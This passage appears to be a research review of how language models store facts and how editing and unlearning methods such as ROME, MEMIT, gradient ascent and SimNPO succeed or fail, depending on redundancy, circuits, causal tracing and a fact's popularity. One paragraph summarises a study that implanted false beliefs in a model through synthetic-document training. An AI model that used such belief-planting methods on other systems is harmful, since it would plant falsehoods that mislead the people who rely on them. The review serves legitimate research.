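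But Chen and colleagues also found that these duplicate neurons helped models learn. When the researchers froze all the other MLP neurons, the models still learned new facts efficiently and kept their old ones. Many of the changes made by ordinary fine-tuning were also in the duplicate neurons. Redundancy may therefore provide more places to make a correction, even though the old answer can also persist in more of them.

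Hochman and colleagues examined redundancy across whole layers. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" (German). They then applied two operations to the vectors at the subject's name.

The first operation, locking, copies the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that later processing can't add anything to it. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" after locking is where the vector has had enough processing, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

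The second operation, isolating, finds which of the earlier layers the answer needs. The researchers ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and saved the vectors. They then passed Merkel's vector through only some of the layers and filled the skipped layers with the Gates vectors. If the model still answered German, it didn't need the skipped layers. The search started at the bottom of the model and always took the longest jump that preserved the answer. For Merkel, a jump straight to layer 5 produced English, but a jump to layer 4 kept the answer German, and the next jump reached layer 8.

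To look for an alternative path, they repeated the search without the upper limit set by locking. They found a different sufficient set of layers for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer than the main paths (about 9.5 steps instead of 6 in Llama and 10.5 instead of 8 in Qwen) and finished much later, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative still produced the right answer.

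These paths could let an error survive an edit. If a developer changed layer 5 and an alternative path skipped that layer, the model could still compute Sydney. But two paths count as different even if they share most of their layers, and an edit to a shared layer would affect both. Hochman and colleagues also caution that the alternative paths could be leftovers from training, and that the model may not use them when it runs normally. The depth of the paths depends partly on the test. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own vector instead of Gates's, Llama's alternative paths finished around layer 18 instead of layer 14. The search could also have missed other paths, because it didn't try every combination of layers.

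Editing a single layer can work even if recall is this redundant, partly because an edit can outweigh the backup routes without closing them all. Suppose the main route gives Sydney a lead of 3 points over Canberra, and backups would restore 2.1 of those points if it failed. Deleting the main route would leave Sydney ahead by 2.1, but an edit that also adds 4 points in Canberra's favour would put Canberra ahead by 1.9.

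*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) attributes the success of ROME and MEMIT to a mechanism it calls overattention, which suppresses the redundant pathways without erasing them. If this is right, the correction works on ordinary prompts despite the redundancy, but the remaining pathways could allow the error to return.

### Facts that imply the old answer

An old answer can also survive in other facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. Suppose that a model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still stores that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, it can work out the deleted fact from the rule

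(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y).

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if no chain of such rules can recover it from the remaining facts. There is often a choice of which facts to delete. Deleting either the marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is would break this chain. Their dataset contains 400 family relationships and 48 rules, and for more than half of its facts they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to delete.

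In tests on four models, four unlearning methods either left the target fact deducible or removed more than 20% of irrelevant facts, even when the target was a single fact. The methods worked better on the larger models, though, which doesn't fit a simple rule that facts are harder to remove from models that know more.

Wang and colleagues studied facts with much more support. They built a graph of facts from the Harry Potter novels and kept those that each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, appeared to know. For each model they chose the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, about 28 per fact for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Each path is a way to infer the fact from other facts. For example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to infer it from knowing that they have the same parents.

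With so many paths, a correction has to be very thorough. If it had a 90% chance of breaking each of 30 paths independently, at least one would remain intact 96% of the time. Real paths share facts, so the true figure would be lower, but breaking most of the paths would still not be enough.

Wang and colleagues scored each method from 0 (the model stayed as confident in the supporting paths as before) to 1 (every path broke). They treated each path as only as strong as its weakest fact. Unlearning the target facts alone scored 0.11 to 0.57 on Gemma and 0.56 to 0.84 on Qwen, depending on the method. When they trained Qwen through small added matrices (LoRA) instead of changing all its weights, three of the five methods scored below zero, meaning the model had become more confident in the supporting paths.

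Removing all the supporting facts as well improved the scores but could do great damage. An alternative, the minimum cut, removes the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path to the target, giving more weight to facts the model is confident about. With one method on Gemma, removing the target facts alone gave a score of 0.39, and the model kept its original answers on 93% of neighbouring facts. The minimum cut raised the score to 0.58 and lowered that share to 84%. Removing all the supporting facts raised the score to almost 1 but lowered the share to 20%.

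These scores measure whether the premises survive, but not whether the model combines them when someone asks about the target. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) comes closer to testing this by asking other language models to judge whether the target can be inferred from the surviving facts, and concludes that standard evaluations overstate how much models forget. But the judges make that inference, not the model being tested. A chatbot that answers "Are Ron and Ginny siblings?" in one step might never use what it knows about their parents.

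Whether neighbouring facts impede a correction also depends on which answer they support. If a model wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital but correctly places Parliament House in Canberra, the second fact supports the correction. Neighbouring facts would entrench an error only if the model had them wrong in the same way. This could happen after an election, when a model trained beforehand might still give the old prime minister, cabinet and governing party.

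*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a consistent body of knowledge can resist claims that contradict it. The researchers implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Claims that conflicted with little of the model's other knowledge, such as a made-up decision by the golfer Dustin Johnson, usually held up when the researchers challenged the model, but claims that contradicted basic science were brittle. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The analogy with real errors is limited because the new claims in these experiments were false and the related knowledge was true, while in most corrections the reverse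 holds.

### Subnetworks that know a fact and resist a new one

In *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) compared how well parts of a model encode a set of facts with how readily those parts learn new answers. They studied circuits, subsets of GPT-2's parameters that can perform a task on their own. To find each circuit, they trained a mask that kept as few parameters as possible while matching the full model's answers on a classification task. One task was to judge statements such as "A cat is a kind of plant", and others tested grammar or attitudes such as risk aversion.

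They then had each circuit predict words instead of classifying statements, and fine-tuned it on altered facts such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of dog". For comparison, they did the same with the circuit's complement, the parameters that the mask had left out. Before editing, circuits with half the model's parameters gave the correct answers higher probability than their complements did. After editing, the complements gave the new answers far higher probability than the circuits did. The table converts the median scores to probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

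| Share of parameters in the circuit | New answer's probability in the circuit | New answer's probability in the complement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 99% |
| 35% | 0.03% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 15% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 91% |

Ge and colleagues compare this resistance to confirmation bias in people and suggest that the parameters that encode a fact most strongly are the hardest to change. But strong encoding of the old answer can't be enough to cause resistance. Before editing, the full model recalled the facts at least as well as any circuit, and it still learned the new answers best.

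Isolating a circuit also badly damaged the network, because Ge and colleagues set every parameter outside the circuit to zero and kept it there during fine-tuning. The 5% circuit had to learn with 95% of the model missing, while its complement had 19 times as many parameters to adjust. That could explain why the smallest circuits were the hardest to change.

The 50% circuits make a fairer comparison because each circuit is the same size as its complement. Ge and colleagues also split the parameters in half at random and found that the two halves learned the new answers about equally well, so losing half the model doesn't by itself explain the difference. But a circuit and its complement could still contain different mixes of parameters. One grammar circuit seems to have kept only about 30% of the attention and MLP parameters, leaving its complement with more than twice as many. The circuit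 for category facts kept 47% to 50% of them, so its resistance is harder to attribute to such an imbalance.

The complements also gave the old answers less probability before editing, so they started closer to the new ones. In the two-answer model above, the final scores correspond to log-odds for the new answer of about +4.4 in the 50% complement and −7.8 in the circuit, a gap of 12. If training affected both in the same way, it could only have narrowed the gap, because each step changes the log-odds less as the new answer becomes more probable. The gap would then have been at least 12 before editing, meaning the odds differed by a factor of more than 150,000. Initial confidence alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so each training step probably also moved the circuits' answers less.

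Like the circuit for category facts, a circuit extracted from a grammar task knew those facts better than its complement and was harder to edit. At the 50% size, the two circuits shared about 61% of their parameters, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The masks may therefore have picked out parameters that GPT-2 needs for many tasks rather than a specific store of facts about cats and dogs. A developer correcting a real error would normally work with the full model, where the new answers were easiest to install.

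## The case that storage tells little about ease of correction

The third view is that knowing how a model stores an error tells a developer little about how hard the error is to correct. The two earlier arguments, that robustness helps correction and that it hinders it, both assume otherwise. On this third view, a correction can work at many points between the question and the answer, including points that have little to do with where the model stores the fact. The main support for the view is a 2023 study of localisation. Later papers have tried to explain that study's result or to find a kind of localisation to which it does not apply.

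### Editing layers where tracing finds little

ROME and MEMIT choose which layers to edit from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces 652 facts that GPT-J got right, one by one. For many of them, the tracing results peaked in the first three of the model's 28 layers or around layers 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Both methods still edit facts successfully, so the paper tests whether editing a given layer works better when tracing finds more of that particular fact there.

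They used ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, and repeated the edit separately at nine different layers. For each attempt they computed

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before),

which is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain. For the same fact and layer they also computed

tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p clean − p noised),

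where p is the probability of the original answer. If noise cuts that probability from 90% to 10%, and restoring the MLP outputs around layer 6 brings it back to 50%, the tracing effect at layer 6 is 0.5.

If tracing found the right place to edit, facts that it located more clearly at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13, so these facts were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

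Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and used regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores (R²) the layer number and the tracing effect could predict. The layer number alone predicted 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Together they predicted 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to the layer number's R².

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation probably comes from the last layer doing worse than the rest. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The last layer would do worse because ROME changes the vector at the subject's last token, and only attention can carry that change to the position where the model answers. No attention layer follows the final MLP layer. At the other layers, ROME failed too rarely for tracing to predict much. That also supports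 the third view, since editing almost any layer worked on the exact prompt.

Generalisation was harder to predict from either the layer number or tracing. On reworded prompts, the layer number explained 27.9% of the variation in ROME's scores, and including the tracing results raised this by 2.4 percentage points.

The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of questions and for a localisation method that sets vectors to zero instead of restoring them. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If any facts are stored in a specific place, these should be, but tracing added only 0.2 points.

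### Making the edit resemble the trace

In tracing, researchers obscure the subject with noise and try to restore the correct answer, whereas in an ordinary edit they leave the subject clear and install a false answer. To find out whether these differences hid a connection between the two, Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing problem. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a cap on how much each weight could change. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

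| Editing problem | What the edit tries to do | Most that tracing added to R² with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more probable | 1.1 points |
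| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise obscures the subject | 3.2 points |

Tracing was almost useless for erasing facts. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because someone who wants to remove a fact would seem to have the most to gain from knowing where it is stored.

The link between tracing results and edit success was strongest for fact forcing with five-layer fine-tuning, where tracing raised R² from 63.4% to 66.6%. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points. Fact forcing has the same noised input and the same goal as tracing. Amplification has that goal too but uses a clear prompt, and its link was weaker, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise. A plausible reason is that obscuring the subject removes information the model's own layers would normally supply, so the edit has to provide what the restored vectors provide in tracing. On a clear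 prompt, the model already recalls the old answer, and the edit has to outweigh it. Even for fact forcing, an editor would have done better to use the same early-to-middle layer for every fact than to follow each fact's trace.

### Why an edit elsewhere can work

Hase and colleagues suggest that the residual stream makes these results possible. Every layer adds to this running total, so an edit can add information before or after the layers that supply the old answer. If layers 16 to 20 put Sydney ahead of Canberra, an edit that outweighs this lead would change the answer at either layer 6 or layer 22, as long as the other layers' contributions stay the same.

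Later layers may behave differently after an edit, since each layer's output depends on the running total from the layers before it. Hase and colleagues point out that reordering a model's layers does great damage, so it should matter where information enters. They left the hypothesis for others to test.

Some researchers have since looked inside edited models. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, treated GPT-2 as a graph of attention heads and MLP layers. They cut each connection in turn and discarded it if the right answer's probability barely fell. With only the remaining connections, fewer than 10% of the total in GPT-2 medium, the model kept over 70% of its original performance on the facts used to find those connections.

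In one case, Yao and colleagues edited a model so that it would answer "Intel". Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 copied the word "controller" from the subject to the last position. After a ROME edit, the same head copied "Intel" instead, because the edit had placed it in the subject's vector. Fine-tuning the model's first layer worked more crudely, making "Intel" the top-ranked token in that layer's output, and it stayed top-ranked in later layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the stored fact unchanged and only add a signal to the circuit. That signal also spread too far, since both edited models named Intel when asked who created Windows Server.

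*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for inspecting edits, gives a similar example. Before an edit, the model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" became the top candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the fact where the model normally stores it, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

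These are single cases, and the early appearance of a new answer doesn't show what happened to the old one. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) gives more direct evidence. When a suitable prefix came before the question, the original answer regained support in MEMIT-edited models at about the depth where it becomes likely in an unedited model.

Hochman and colleagues found that recall takes several steps. They suggest that an edit succeeds by changing the subject's vector at a stage that recall has to pass through, which need not be where the model stores the fact. When they replaced the vector that these steps produced with another subject's vector from that point on, the model lost the correct answer in over 99% of cases on the main paths and over 94% on the alternatives. A change to this vector could therefore override a fact whichever layers had supplied it. However, this evidence comes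 from recall in unedited models.

The two explanations make different predictions about layers that recall can skip. An edit that must act at a necessary stage should fail at those layers, but one that adds a signal could still work there. Hochman and colleagues found at least one skippable layer in the main path for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. ROME's high scores at nearly every tested layer of GPT-J fit the added-signal explanation better, although nobody has shown which of those layers GPT-J could skip.

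### Localising the edit instead of the fact

Some researchers accept the negative result about tracing and look for a better guide to editing. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) analysed models after editing instead of before. They measured how much each attention and MLP layer's output changed the log-probability of the old and new answers, and compared these contributions with those in the unedited model. Successful edits followed a similar pattern across four editing methods. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers both suppressed the old one.

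They used this pattern to design MEGA, which leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal vectors while it runs, whenever a prompt seems to concern the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, MEGA averaged 0.96 over five measures and ROME 0.62. But SAKE, an earlier method that shifts vectors only at the last layer, averaged 0.93. Most of MEGA's lead over ROME came from two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new answer. MEGA scored 1.00 on both and SAKE 0.99, while ROME scored 0.36 and 0.07. So most of the gain seems to come from shifting the vectors, and less from the choice of layers.

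The choice of layers to steer was also fairly flexible. Steering layers 15 to 40 or 31 to 47 gave 0.96, while steering layers 0 to 25 gave 0.60. The analysis was a reason to avoid early layers, but it didn't identify a single place to steer. On a second set of edits, which tested aliases and logical consequences, MEGA tied with SAKE on GPT-2 XL at 0.50 and fell behind ROME on LLaMA-2, with 0.42 against ROME's 0.50.

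The best layer to change also depends on the method. ROME installed the new answer on every exact prompt by editing layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, but steering layer 15 or layer 20 alone with MEGA worked for fewer than 3% of the same facts. ROME acts on the subject's vector, whereas MEGA learns its shift from vectors at the last position, which probably hold little information about the subject at that depth. A layer can therefore work well for one method and badly for another, even though the model stores the fact in the same way.

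### Do circuits do better than layers?

Another reply is that locating facts by whole layer is too coarse and testing corrections on exact prompts is too easy. A correction should also work when the fact is one step in a longer chain of reasoning, and for that an editor may have to know which components use the fact as well as which ones store it.

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies questions such as "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". The model tends to find the country in its early layers and the capital in later ones. An edit confined to the layers used for one step can therefore miss a fact that the model looks up in the other. CaKE trains the model on invented exercises, some of which require the new fact in the first step and some in the second. One exercise gives three people clothes of different colours and asks for the citizenship of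 the person in green. Another gives the page of a book on which each country appears and asks for the page with a particular person's country.

On MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts, CaKE raised LLaMA-3 8B to 57.3%, compared with 17.6% for ROME and 27.6% for training on plain statements of the new fact. The gains came from CaKE's training exercises, which Yao and colleagues chose with help from the circuit analysis. They didn't come from choosing the right weights, because CaKE trains small added matrices in every layer. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the advantage over training on plain statements shrank from about 30 points to 12.

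Circuit-based editing restricts which weights training can change. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to the difference between its answers to a multi-step question and a matching question about a different subject. They keep the top few thousand connections and train only the modules involved in them. Using 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large, they compared the results of training different parts of the model.

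| Parts that training could change | Accuracy on the edited fact | Accuracy on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The selected circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| The whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLP layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Equally many random connections | 26.4% | 15.1% |

This is the best evidence that localisation itself can help, since training the circuit worked better than training either a random selection of parts or the whole model. The comparison with the random selection shows that training fewer parts is not enough on its own.

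However, the method relies on information that a developer would usually lack. Zhao and colleagues find the circuit with a multi-step prompt built from the same test case, so they know before editing which consequence will be tested. Someone correcting a model's answer for Australia's capital to Canberra couldn't list every question that depends on that fact.

It is also unclear whether each fact needs its own circuit. The circuits for different facts overlapped much more than random sets of the same size, and Zhao and colleagues suggest reusing them to save computation. If one fact's circuit worked equally well for editing another, the gain would come from knowing how the model handles multi-step questions in general. That would resemble the earlier finding that editing a good default layer worked better than editing the layer traced for each fact. The method beat CaKE by 15 points on multi-step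 questions in GPT-2 Large but by only 3 points in GPT-J, where the two did equally well on direct questions.

### When the storage location is known

Tracing might be a poor guide to editing simply because it finds the wrong place. To check this, researchers need a model in which they know where the information is. For *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided invented personal profiles into six groups and let each group's data change only its own random 5% of most of the model's weights. Then they tried to make the models unlearn three of the groups.

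A method's precision is how often its changes ranked a weight that held the unwanted data above one that didn't, so chance is 50%. SimNPO, a leading method that trains without a chosen location, scored 51.5% for email addresses in the smaller model. The two methods that choose where to edit did no better. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method that knew the true location and scored 91.5%, so location hardly mattered for stopping the model from answering.

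Location mattered more after the removal, when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's data and asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses, though SimNPO protected phone and licence numbers equally well. The two methods also use different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of the difference, the third view holds for getting a new output but is weaker for making the change last. However, these experiments only removed information, and the researchers had assigned its location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may not confine a fact to any such set of weights.

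### Location is not strength

The evidence against tracing is about where a model stores a fact. It doesn't show whether a correction is harder when the model is more confident in its old answer or saw that answer more often in training.

The tracing effect in the main regressions doesn't show how confident the model was, because it divides the probability recovered by restoring a layer by the probability that noise removed. Suppose noise cuts one answer from 90% to 10% and another from 30% to 10%. If restoring a layer brings the first back to 50% and the second to 20%, both have a tracing effect of 0.5, although the model originally gave the first answer three times the probability of the second. Hase and colleagues got similar results with unscaled effects, but those depend on both the model's confidence and the fact's location, so they don't isolate either. None of the regressions included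 training frequency.

The rewrite score also doesn't measure how large a change an edit required. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, and a firmly held fact might need a much larger change to reach the same 99%. Even the test on the 74 concentrated facts only compared layers within that group, so it didn't show whether those facts were easier to edit than facts spread over many layers. An error learned from thousands of documents could be harder to replace at every layer than a rare one, and tracing still wouldn't help choose which layer to edit.

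## Whether strongly held facts are harder to replace

Several studies compare strongly and weakly held facts directly, and their results seem to conflict, largely because they test corrections differently. Popular and often-repeated facts tend to resist correction, yet one study found no link between the old answer's probability and the success of an edit. A fact's former strength makes little difference when researchers ask for the fact in exactly the form they used for the correction, but it matters more when they reword the question or ask in another format.

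### Popular facts and reworded prompts

In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) grouped CounterFact facts by popularity and edited them in Llama-2 with ROME and MEMIT. None of their three measures of popularity counts how often a fact appeared in the training data.

| Measure | What it counts | Shortfall on rewordings with ROME | Shortfall with MEMIT |
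|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | 14 points | 11 points |
| Connection | The subject's links in Wikidata, a public database of facts | 21 points | 13 points |
| Co-occurrence | Two-step paths between subject and old answer in Wikidata | 9 points | 7 points |

Success on the exact prompts stayed high and fell only slightly as popularity rose. On reworded prompts it fell much further, and the table shows roughly how far the most popular facts were below the average. ROME averaged 74.7% on reworded prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model, so a shortfall of 21 points would leave about 54%.

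The drop was largest for the subject's total number of links and smallest for co-occurrence, the measure closest to the individual fact because it counts connections between the subject and the old answer. Edits to Australia's capital might therefore be fragile mainly because the model stores so many other facts about Australia, and less because it associates Australia with Sydney. This evidence is tentative, since the three scales are hard to compare.

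Popularity was also a poor guide to what the model could recall. When Ma and colleagues prompted unedited Llama-2 with sample questions and answers, it recalled 57% of the original CounterFact answers. For most relations, the rank correlation between popularity and recall was only 0.1 to 0.3, so the model may fail to recall a fact even when its subject is famous.

Editing benchmarks may still make correction look easier than it is. The subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically had 100 to 1,000 page views a month, while those in ordinary question-answering datasets had 10,000 to 100,000. People are more likely to ask a chatbot about the more popular subjects, and facts about those subjects seem harder to edit.

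### How unlikely the new answer was

The team behind the earlier circuit experiments looked at the replacement instead of the original. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, defined two quantities, both for the exact prompt used in the edit:

perplexingness = −log(new answer's probability before the edit)

ineffectiveness = −log(new answer's probability after the edit)

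With natural logarithms, a new answer with an initial probability of 1% has a perplexingness of 4.6, and one with an initial probability of 0.01% has a perplexingness of 9.2. The researchers made 2,000 CounterFact edits for each of three models and calculated the correlation between the two quantities. The editing methods included LoRA, which trains small added matrices.

| Model | Fine-tuning one layer | LoRA | ROME | MEMIT |
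|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

All twelve correlations were statistically significant, but the largest accounted for 41% of the variation in ineffectiveness and the smallest for only 0.4%. With ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, the largest of the three models, the new answer's starting point hardly mattered.

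A positive correlation also doesn't prove that improbable answers resist editing, because it compares the same measurement before and after the edit. Suppose an edit multiplies every new answer's probability by 50. An answer that starts at 1% reaches 50%, and one that starts at 0.01% reaches only 0.5%. The correlation would be perfect, although the edit moved both answers equally far on a logarithmic scale. An edit that did nothing would also produce a perfect correlation. Some of the higher correlations may therefore reflect weak edits that barely changed the answers' probabilities.

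Ge and colleagues also tested whether the old answer's probability predicted the result of the edit and found no significant correlation. They mention this briefly and give no figures, so it is weak evidence against a small effect.

A test of REMEDI points the same way. This method, from Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, leaves the weights alone and changes the subject's vector while the model runs:

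new subject vector = old subject vector + W × (vector for the new attribute) + b.

The attribute's vector comes from a sentence that states the new fact. The researchers trained the matrix W and the offset b on 5,000 CounterFact examples, with a loss that rewarded the new answer and penalised the old one. They then tested 5,000 other edits in GPT-J, grouped by whether the unedited model had ranked the true answer above the false one.

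For the 4,184 facts that the model knew in this sense, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.0% of cases. For the other 816 it did so in 98.8%, a difference of only a handful of failures. Edits to known facts scored higher on two other measures. The text the model then generated was slightly more similar to descriptions of things that really have the new attribute (30.5 against 27.3), and it kept more of the subject's original description (25.2 against 22.5). Hernandez and colleagues caution that these differences could be noise. Prior knowledge didn't block the edits, but the bar for knowledge was low, since a model could pass by giving the true answer a probability of 2% and the false one 1%.

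REMEDI may also succeed because its edits are so large. For CounterFact facts, the vector it added was many times longer than the subject's own vector at that layer, so it could have overwhelmed weak and strong associations alike. The added vectors were much shorter on average when the researchers used REMEDI to assign occupations to people identified only by a first name, about whom GPT-J should have no stored facts. Overriding a stored fact may therefore take a larger vector, but the researchers made the two kinds of edit at different layers, which could also explain the difference.

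### Reconciling the two results

The popularity result and the null result conflict less than their summaries suggest. Ge and colleagues, who reported the null result, scored edits on the exact prompt, where Ma and colleagues also found that popularity made little difference. Ma and colleagues found the large drops on reworded prompts, which the null result doesn't cover.

A simple model of a ROME edit shows how an old answer's strength could matter for one test and not the other. Let L be the old answer's lead in logits before the edit, and m the lead that the editor wants the new answer to have afterwards. The edit has to shift the scores by L + m. A rewording receives only a fraction f of that shift, depending on how well its key matches the edited one. If the old answer had the same lead under both wordings, the new answer's lead on the rewording is

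f(L + m) − L = fm − (1 − f)L.

The table takes m = 4 and f = 0.7.

| Old answer's lead before the edit | New answer's lead on the exact prompt | New answer's lead on the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4 | −0.2 |

The editor makes a larger change for a stronger fact, so the edit always appears equally successful on the exact prompt. On the rewording, each extra point in the old answer's original lead lowers the new answer's margin by 0.3 points, and eventually the old answer scores higher. If the key matched perfectly (f = 1), the strength of the old fact wouldn't affect the result on either prompt.

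The old answer's probability is also a poor measure of its lead. Among facts that a model recalls, this probability might range from 30% to 99%, which changes the lead over a given new answer by only 1.2. The new answer's initial probability might range from 0.0001% to 1%, which changes the lead by 9.2. Most of the variation in the lead would then come from the new answer, so a study could easily detect the new answer's influence and miss the old one's.

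Many CounterFact facts aren't firmly held before editing. For 16% of them, Llama-2 assigned the original answer no higher probability than the false replacement. In these cases the edit may have to overcome some third word, so the original answer's probability is a poor measure of what the edit must displace.

A popular subject tends to have more related facts in the model, and probably more names and contexts, which could make its keys less stable. That would lower f in the formula above without changing L. Any mixture of these causes could produce the drops on rewordings, so the drops are better evidence that facts about well-known subjects are hard to edit than that confidence makes them hard to edit.

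### Unlearning facts that training repeated

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, controlled frequency directly. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, about a sixth of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. The models also practised answering questions about half of the people. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on questions about the other half, which they had to answer from the biographies alone, whether a biography was frequent or not.

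Next, the researchers used only question-and-answer pairs to make the models unlearn one attribute, such as each person's employer, for either the frequent or the infrequent group. They then retested the models on the questions and had them complete biographical sentences that stopped just before the attribute. With gradient ascent on the smallest model, question scores fell well below 20% at a similar pace for both groups. On the biographies, the model still scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the infrequent one.

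This resembles the editing result. Frequency hardly affected results in the format used for unlearning, but it affected how much the model could still produce in another format. The gap persisted in the larger models and with SimNPO, a method that also makes the answers less likely. Larger models kept more of the biographical knowledge overall, even as their answers to the questions disappeared.

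The extra resistance may not come from repetition alone, because the frequent biographies also had more varied wording. Krishnan and colleagues drew a new sentence template each time they repeated a biography, and Allen-Zhu and Li had found that varied wording makes biographical details easier to extract.

Refusal training was the exception. It taught the models to answer "I don't know" but left the underlying facts almost untouched whatever their frequency, and scores on the biographies never fell below 98% for either group. Of the methods in the study, it is the closest to a correction because it trains the model to give a new answer. A model trained this way might decline to name Australia's capital when asked but still complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney".

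To test real facts, the researchers used OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They took facts about capitals, facts about book authors and a mixed set from zsRE, and counted how often each subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other. The typical fact in the frequent group had at least 100 times as many co-occurrences as the typical fact in the infrequent group. The researchers asked the model for the facts in paraphrased questions and had it judge whether proposed answers were true or false.

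When damage to the model's other abilities was equal, frequent facts survived better than infrequent ones. In some runs the model stopped giving the frequent facts in its own words, but its true-or-false performance on them stayed at 99% or more of the original level. Infrequent facts declined more on both tests. Frequency wasn't randomly assigned in this experiment, and a capital that the training text mentions often probably has more related facts around it too. Still, the result agrees with the controlled experiment, which makes a real effect of frequency more plausible.

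Krishnan and colleagues tested removal. They didn't train the models to give a different employer or capital, which would have tested replacement. The earlier log-odds calculation gives a reason to expect removal to exaggerate the difficulty, because pushing down a confident answer is slow at first, while training towards a new one isn't.

### Studies that complicate the link

How hard a fact is to remove may depend on how the model learned it as well as how often it appeared in training. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models that process both images and text on real faces and landmarks known from pre-training and on invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under identical unlearning settings, performance on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass through the data. Knowledge from pre-training decayed much more slowly in both models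 shown.

Chew and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why knowledge from pre-training is harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. Restoring a model's weights from before fine-tuning removes what it learned there without losing other knowledge, but no such earlier version exists for pre-training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, removing pre-trained knowledge must also remove some other knowledge. This argument depends on how facts are entangled with each other, so it would apply even to a fact that the model held with modest confidence. Their comparison of real and invented items doesn't isolate strength either, because the items also differ in how recently the model learned them and in how much other information it has about them.

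In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) repeated examples 1, 10 or 100 times in the training data of a translation model. Some were ordinary English-German sentence pairs and others were random strings of characters. The researchers then used gradient ascent to unlearn examples and measured both forgetting and translation quality. In an appendix, they conclude that harder sentence pairs with more repetitions had slightly better trade-offs between the two, because unlearning was less likely to overshoot and make those pairs less probable than in a model that had never seen them. But in the main text, they introduce the experiments by saying that unlearning more memorised or more difficult examples does more damage. These statements conflict, so the paper doesn't settle whether repetition makes unlearning more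 damaging.

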